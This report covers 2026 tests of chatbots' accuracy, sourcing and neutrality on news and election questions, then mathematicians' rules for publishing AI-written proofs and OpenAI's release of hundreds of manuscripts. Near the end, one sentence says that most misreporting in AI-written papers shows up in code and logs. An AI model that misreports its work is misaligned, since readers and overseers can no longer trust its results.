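The models in the study are now old, but the EBU was still citing the study's figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026) reports that a Polish research organisation repeated the study and presented similar results in January 2026.

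### NewsBench

*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes a more detailed test, which uses newer models and standards that experts wrote down in advance. To develop it, the start-up Forum AI interviewed senior journalists, policy experts, intelligence professionals and government leaders about how they judge political information, and turned their responses into guidelines. Specialists with a range of viewpoints then applied the guidelines to real AI answers, and the team revised the wording until the specialists' agreement stopped improving. Senior experts settled the remaining disagreements. Finally, the team adjusted AI judges until their grades were close to the experts'.

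The guidelines cover three things:

- **Source quality.** Experts sort each cited source into one of six types, from primary documents to informal posts, and flag media that a state controls.
- **Factuality.** They check each claim in an answer separately, and mark it false only if clear evidence contradicts it.
- **Neutrality.** They follow a flowchart that depends on the question. If a question contains a false premise, for example, the answer should correct it without leaning too far the other way.

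Wilde and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. On new material, alpha was 0.83 for the type of source and 0.72 for neutrality, but only 0.39 for whether a claim was true. Since about a fifth of the claims in that test were false, an alpha of 0.39 implies that two experts would disagree about roughly one claim in five, compared with about one in three by chance.

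Experts agreed more about neutrality than about facts. Wilde and colleagues found that most of the disagreements concerned how strictly to read a claim rather than what had happened. One answer said that "most states" openly see a serious problem with the legitimacy of the UN Security Council. Many states do, but experts could reasonably disagree about whether the evidence supports "most". A newspaper editor settles such questions by asking the writer for a more exact word. An AI system could avoid many of them by being more exact itself, in this case by naming or counting the states.

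The team put 3,135 questions to four models in May 2026, with web search available. Nearly half the questions came from real online discussions.

| Model | Answers judged neutral | Answers with no false claim | Source quality (out of 100) | Usual direction of slanted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.2% | 58.9% | 81.5 | Left |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 75.4% | 78.8 | Left |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.8% | 91.1% | 74.3 | Left |
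| Grok 4.3 | 70.1% | 57.1% | 73.7 | Right |

Claude had the best sources, but four in ten of its answers contained a false claim, while GPT-5.5 had weaker sources and far fewer false claims. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* quotes Forum AI's conclusion that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain hidden errors. A reader who judges answers by their lists of sources could therefore easily trust an inaccurate one.

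GPT-5.5's lead on facts is less certain than it looks, because the AI judge that checked the claims ran partly on GPT-5.5 and may share its mistakes, although it could look up evidence on the web. The judge also marked some true claims as false. After senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 disputed cases, Wilde and colleagues estimated that about 85% of the judge's "false" verdicts were correct or defensible, so the true error rates are probably somewhat lower than reported for at least some models. Forum AI keeps the full neutrality flowcharts private, so outsiders can't check how it reached its verdicts on neutrality.

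### Why the errors cluster

Claude's answers contained about 17 claims each, of which 4.3% were false. If every claim had the same independent chance of being false, the share of answers with at least one false claim would be:

1 − (1 − 0.043)^17 ≈ 53%

The actual share was 41%. The other models show a gap in the same direction:

| Model | Claims per answer | False claims | Answers with an error, if independent | Answers with an error, actual |
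|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.0 | 4.30% | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.5 | 3.07% | 30% | 25% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.9 | 0.85% | 11% | 9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 19.0 | 3.62% | 50% | 43% |

So the false claims are concentrated in fewer answers than they would be if errors were independent. One likely reason is that a single misunderstanding, such as confusing two politicians, makes several claims false at once. Differences in answer length could also explain much of the gap. If half of Claude's answers had 4 claims and half had 30, independent errors would affect about 45% of them. The calculation is approximate because Wilde and colleagues averaged the false-claim rate across answers instead of across all claims.

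On these figures, Claude answers with at least one false claim have about 1.8 on average, so an editor who finds one mistake should look for another before publishing.

### Later tests disagree

By November 2026, Forum AI had tested eight models on election questions, and AFP reports that almost 40% of the answers contained a factual error. In October, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good found a clear factual error in only 5.1% of answers from seven chatbots, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). The two groups asked different questions and may have counted errors differently. A checker who examines each claim in an answer will find more mistakes than one who looks for clear errors in the answer as a whole.

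Some of the mistakes behind the lower figure were still serious. On questions about how to vote, 13.9% of answers were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could have led someone to miss a deadline or skip a required step. Claude and Copilot made three-quarters of the clear errors. Anthropic objected that the researchers had tested Claude partly through a developers' interface, where some safeguards may not have been active. The researchers replied that they had compared that interface with the public website and found similar results.

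Neither NewsBench nor the EBU study graded human journalists' stories in the same way, so they can't show whether readers would be better off with a newspaper. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks disinformation, did compare chatbots with search engines, which people already use, by testing both on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

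## How mathematicians set rules for publishing AI-written proofs in 2026

Scientists, journalists and intelligence analysts wrote their rules for people, but in September 2026 nine mathematicians wrote rules for AI companies that release proofs nobody yet understands. OpenAI consulted the mathematicians and released hundreds of proofs a week later. The rules were voluntary, so outsiders could see which ones the company chose to follow.

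### From a secret list to an advisory group

Mathematicians already had complaints about how AI companies published their results before the Navier–Stokes paper and the Fields medallists' letter appeared in September. Experts who read the ten proofs OpenAI published in August told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

Later that month, OpenAI said an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. It did not name the problems or say when it would publish the solutions, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. A doctoral student writing a thesis on an open problem could not find out whether OpenAI claimed to have resolved it.

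OpenAI responded to the letter by approaching several mathematicians about an external advisory board. With the company's agreement, they instead formed an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), and invited others to join. AGMAI offers advice to any AI company whose models are likely to affect mathematics significantly. Its nine members accept no payment for this work. They include Timothy Gowers, who declined to sign the medallists' letter, and Martin Hairer, who signed it.

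In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) expected AI companies to use the group's statements for publicity and accepted that they could ignore its advice. But Hairer argued that mathematicians could hardly complain about the results if they refused to tell the companies how to do better. Jerome Buzzi commented under the post that companies with any interest in academic standards could easily have hired mathematicians to help. But hired advisers would have been less free to criticise their employer in public, and AGMAI's first recommendations began with a criticism.

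### What AGMAI asked for

AGMAI asked mathematicians how AI companies should release results and received more than 600 replies. It published its recommendations on 29 September. According to AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a "clear plurality" of respondents supported the recommendations, though a plurality can be less than half.

AGMAI began by asking companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that other researchers can't use. It feared a two-tier system in which the companies get ahead of everyone else and mathematicians become alienated from their own subject, according to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*. Alonso's *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»* (2026) notes that AGMAI also wants fair access to the technology. AGMAI's other rules are for companies that continue the private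 testing.

If a mathematician fully understands a paper and takes responsibility for it, AGMAI wants the usual customs to apply. The mathematician should post the paper publicly, submit it to a journal and give talks about it. For a paper that nobody yet understands, the company should:

- search the literature for related ideas and cite the papers that introduced them, even if the model found the ideas independently
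- have a model rewrite the proof as a conventional paper, with a friendly introduction and precise statements
- deposit the paper in a scholarly repository that no AI company controls, and that gives it a permanent identifier and records every change
- publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time it took and the estimated cost of the computing
- formalise the proof as far as possible, and state clearly what remains unformalised
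- explain how it came to use AI on the problem and, if it releases many results at once, how it chose the problems and how many others of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve
- help pay for the work of understanding the result.

AGMAI wants existing nonprofits to decide how to spend the money, so that the companies don't direct how mathematicians study the results. It also asks companies not to use mathematical results as marketing.

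The *Leiden Declaration* leaves responsibility for correctness with human authors, but AGMAI makes a large concession by accepting that some proofs will appear before anyone can take that responsibility. It asks the company to make sure that human understanding follows. A company can pay for seminars and publish corrections, but if none of its employees understands a proof, nobody there can explain a puzzling step to a reader.

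### What OpenAI did a week later

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on GitHub, sorted into 372 families that could each include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. The manuscripts came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. One family concerns the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous question about how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems.

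In OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company said it had drawn on AGMAI's advice. It followed some of the rules closely and others hardly at all:

| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI did | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on private models | Used a private model and planned further tests | No |
| Publish results as soon as possible | Published within weeks of announcing more than 100 solutions | Mostly |
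| Search the literature and credit earlier ideas | Promised better citations in future releases | In part |
| Write readable papers | Promised clearer papers in future releases | In part |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository while exploring alternatives | No |
| Record every change | Kept earlier versions public | Yes |
| Name the model and publish the prompts | Did neither | No |
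| Summarise the reasoning behind each result | Published summaries for 10 of the 372 families | Barely |
| Give the time and cost for each result | Gave an average, equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking | In part |
| Formalise proofs as far as possible and state what remains | Formalised about 42% of the main results and warned that others might contain errors | In part |
| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Gave the total number of problems it had tried | In part |
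| Pay for human understanding through outside nonprofits | Promised to fund workshops and conferences, without giving dates | Not yet |

OpenAI gave the total of 4,000 problems, which was an improvement on August, when it did not say how many other problems it had tried. If each family answers one problem, the model produced a result worth publishing on about 9% of them. This is only a rough guide to its reliability, because the other problems may have been easier or harder, and some may have had solutions that OpenAI thought too minor to publish. A mathematician would need the list of failures, sorted by subject, to know how often the model solves geometry problems.

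Readers need the missing prompts more to judge what the model can do than to decide whether a theorem is true. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, as saying that people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model to replicate the results. Publishing the prompts would be an easier first step. If a prompt contained the main idea of a proof, readers could then see that a person deserved some of the credit.

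Hairer's worry about publicity also proved justified. Engadget reported that OpenAI's "new advisory group" had confirmed the breakthroughs, although AGMAI does not belong to OpenAI. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports AGMAI's position that its involvement did not validate the results and that publication was only a first step towards understanding them. A group that advises a company on how to publish results should expect some readers to think it has checked them.

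### Errors within a day

On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. The company also revised 14 others, repairing proofs, clarifying assumptions and correcting some claims, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Each withdrawn manuscript now carries a note explaining the gap.

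According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI said it had found the problems in an internal audit, and a company representative told Retraction Watch that OpenAI had published about half the results without full verification. An audit that finds errors within a day of publication could probably have found them beforehand with little delay.

Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that OpenAI should have announced the proofs verified in Lean first. That would have protected readers from the sign error, but it would also have kept the other results secret for longer, while people continued to work on problems the model might already have solved. AGMAI's rule avoids this delay by letting companies publish unformalised proofs if they clearly label them as such. Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), which sorts the results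 in computer science and related fields, puts a badge on each family that has a formal version, so readers can see which results need more caution.

Some readers needed more help than a label. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the 40-page list of summaries overwhelming. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory and found only seven relevant and one formally verified, Infobae reports. At one manuscript per day, which is very fast for research mathematics, a single reader working every day would need nearly two years to read all 722.

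A formal proof can also make a different argument from the written proof it accompanies. In a study posted on 6 October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof for the Navier–Stokes problem did not match the argument in OpenAI's paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution. OpenAI said its models may have produced two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. AGMAI had suggested that companies publish machine-readable links between the written proof and the formal one. If OpenAI had tried to make those links, it would probably have noticed the mismatch.

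Around 11 October the repository contained 719 manuscripts, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, and about 42% of the main results had a formal version. OpenAI added two more manuscripts on 26 October and has said it will keep adding formal proofs.

### The call to stop working with OpenAI

Two days after the release, the Association for Human Mathematics, an American organisation, urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done", it said. It saw the release of more than 700 files at once as a display of power rather than scholarship. It also accused OpenAI of using AGMAI's advice while ignoring its main request, to stop the private testing.

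The association reportedly had 752 members at the time and has since passed 1,000, according to *Plus de mille mathématiciens s'engagent à ne pas utiliser l'IA*. Its "vegetarian" members promise not to work with AI companies or use chatbots to write papers, lecture notes or books. "Vegans" also avoid AI in all their research. One vegetarian, Sam Raskin of Yale University, complains that some leading mathematicians take money from Anthropic or OpenAI without necessarily disclosing it. Disclosure would help whatever one thinks of the boycott, because readers need to know whether a mathematician who praises a company's proof is paid by that company.

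A boycott could have more effect than the association's size suggests, since OpenAI depends on specialists to explain its results, and in some fields only a few people could do this. But a boycott could also deprive mathematicians of influence over how companies publish. OpenAI's count of attempted problems and its public record of corrections both match recommendations that AGMAI made after talking to the company. However, AGMAI's talks did not get OpenAI to stop private testing, the association's main concern.

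### The Harvard summit

On 22 and 23 October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard University's Center of Mathematical Sciences and Applications (CMSA) to consider what to change in their own profession. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that mathematicians give less credit to whoever proves a result first, especially if AI tools could produce the proof with little work, and more to people who turn a verified AI proof into readable mathematics, ask new questions or maintain formal libraries. It also recommends that departments consider this work when they hire and promote people.

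This would give mathematicians a career reason to do the work that AGMAI wants companies to pay for. A young mathematician who now spends a year explaining an AI-written proof may have nothing to show a hiring committee that counts new theorems. The Harvard group also wants departments to value a person's independent proof even when an AI system has proved the same result, and to preserve ways of contributing to mathematics that don't depend on AI.

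The group suggests that large teams could list who did what, as laboratory scientists do. If a paper doesn't clearly separate the roles, its authors should collectively understand it in detail and take responsibility for its claims. Neither formal verification nor checking by AI removes that duty. A proof that nobody understands would therefore need to appear elsewhere, and the group supports repositories for AI-generated results.

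The Harvard group's advice on citations could make it harder to trace ideas to their origin. The group says that later papers using a result should cite the references most helpful to the reader, which will often be a recent explanation instead of the original. AGMAI wants an AI-written paper to cite whoever introduced an idea. The two rules are compatible, but a reader who follows the citations will reach the person who had the idea only if the explanation names the original source.

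### The Yang–Mills committee

On 26 October OpenAI announced another set of results and tried three ways of releasing them. It published the mathematics for anyone to explain. For computer science, it published the model's output and asked outside experts to write explanations. It let a committee of five physicists decide when to release the physics results, and they initially kept them private. According to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, OpenAI said it would seek no academic credit for its models' discoveries and made the expert groups responsible for checking that the results credited earlier work. AGMAI had wanted OpenAI to check this itself before releasing anything.

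In the main physics result, the model proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe forces between particles, is mathematically well defined. This is half of a Millennium Prize problem. According to OpenAI's announcement, which Woit (2026) quotes in *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, the model finished the written proof on 9 September and the company finished the Lean version on 16 October. AGMAI called for the details to be public immediately.

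The committee, led by David Gross, accepted the proof on 10 November after checking that the Lean code, about a million lines long, matched the problem it was supposed to solve. But the members did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) also said, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, that the human work behind the proof had not received proper credit. The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, an AGMAI member who helped write the official statement of the problem, told a journalist that ten Balabans could have finished the proof by the 1990s. Checking the proof in Lean could not have revealed the lack of credit, because a formal proof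 can be correct without naming anyone.

The committee published the Lean code in November but withheld the written proof until late that month, arguing that it had a responsibility to check such an important claim before distributing it. Peter Woit of Columbia University objects in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that OpenAI had already publicised the claim, so withholding the proof only prevented others from challenging it. He adds in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that within hours of the code's release, other groups were using AI agents to write their own explanations of it.

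Woit also disputes that the theorem amounts to half the prize problem. The official statement excludes proofs that show some limiting theory exists without establishing important properties of it, and Woit thinks OpenAI's proof is of this kind. The committee disagreed. One reason to trust its reading is that one of its members, Arthur Jaffe, wrote the official statement with Witten, but other specialists could not examine the full argument until the written proof was public.

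Critics objected in October when OpenAI published proofs before checking them, and in November when the committee delayed publishing a proof in order to check it. These complaints are consistent, because a company can avoid both. It can keep a result private while checking it, or publish it immediately and label what it has not checked. If it announces the result but withholds the evidence, people cannot test the claim.

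### Which rules would work without formal proof

AGMAI's rule on failed attempts would do even more good in economics or medicine than in mathematics, where selective reporting can't make a proved theorem false. Suppose an agent tests 4,000 policies and reports that 372 work. If its test detects 80% of the policies that really work and wrongly approves 5% of those that don't, about half of the 372 successes will be false. A reader who saw only the 372 papers couldn't work this out.

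Outside mathematics, a company can't offer a Lean proof, but it can label each claim by how thoroughly it has been checked. A useful label would distinguish a result that another team has confirmed with new data from one that someone has only reproduced by rerunning the original code. Townsend's advice to release verified results first also matters more when people might act on a result quickly. A sign error in a drug study could make a harmful treatment look helpful, and some patients might take it before the company withdrew the paper.

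The company should also record which results depend on which. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because two relied on a construction that the error had invalidated. If 30 papers on school funding all used one faulty estimate of teachers' pay, a list of dependencies would let the company warn readers of all 30 at once.

Outside mathematics, readable papers need more care, because good writing can make a weak analysis more convincing. AGMAI encourages companies to release the model's original output alongside the polished version, but doesn't require it. For experiments, releasing the code and complete logs should be compulsory, because most of the misreporting in AI-written papers shows up there.

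The funding rule needs little change to work in economics. A company that releases hundreds of papers could pay a nonprofit to choose independent economists, who would replicate a random sample of the papers.

For long-range forecasts, an independent repository may be the most useful of AGMAI's ideas, because nobody can formalise a forecast about 2040 or check it by rerunning code. If a company has to deposit every forecast there on the day it makes it, and can't edit or delete it afterwards, readers in 2040 will be able to count the failures as well as the successes.
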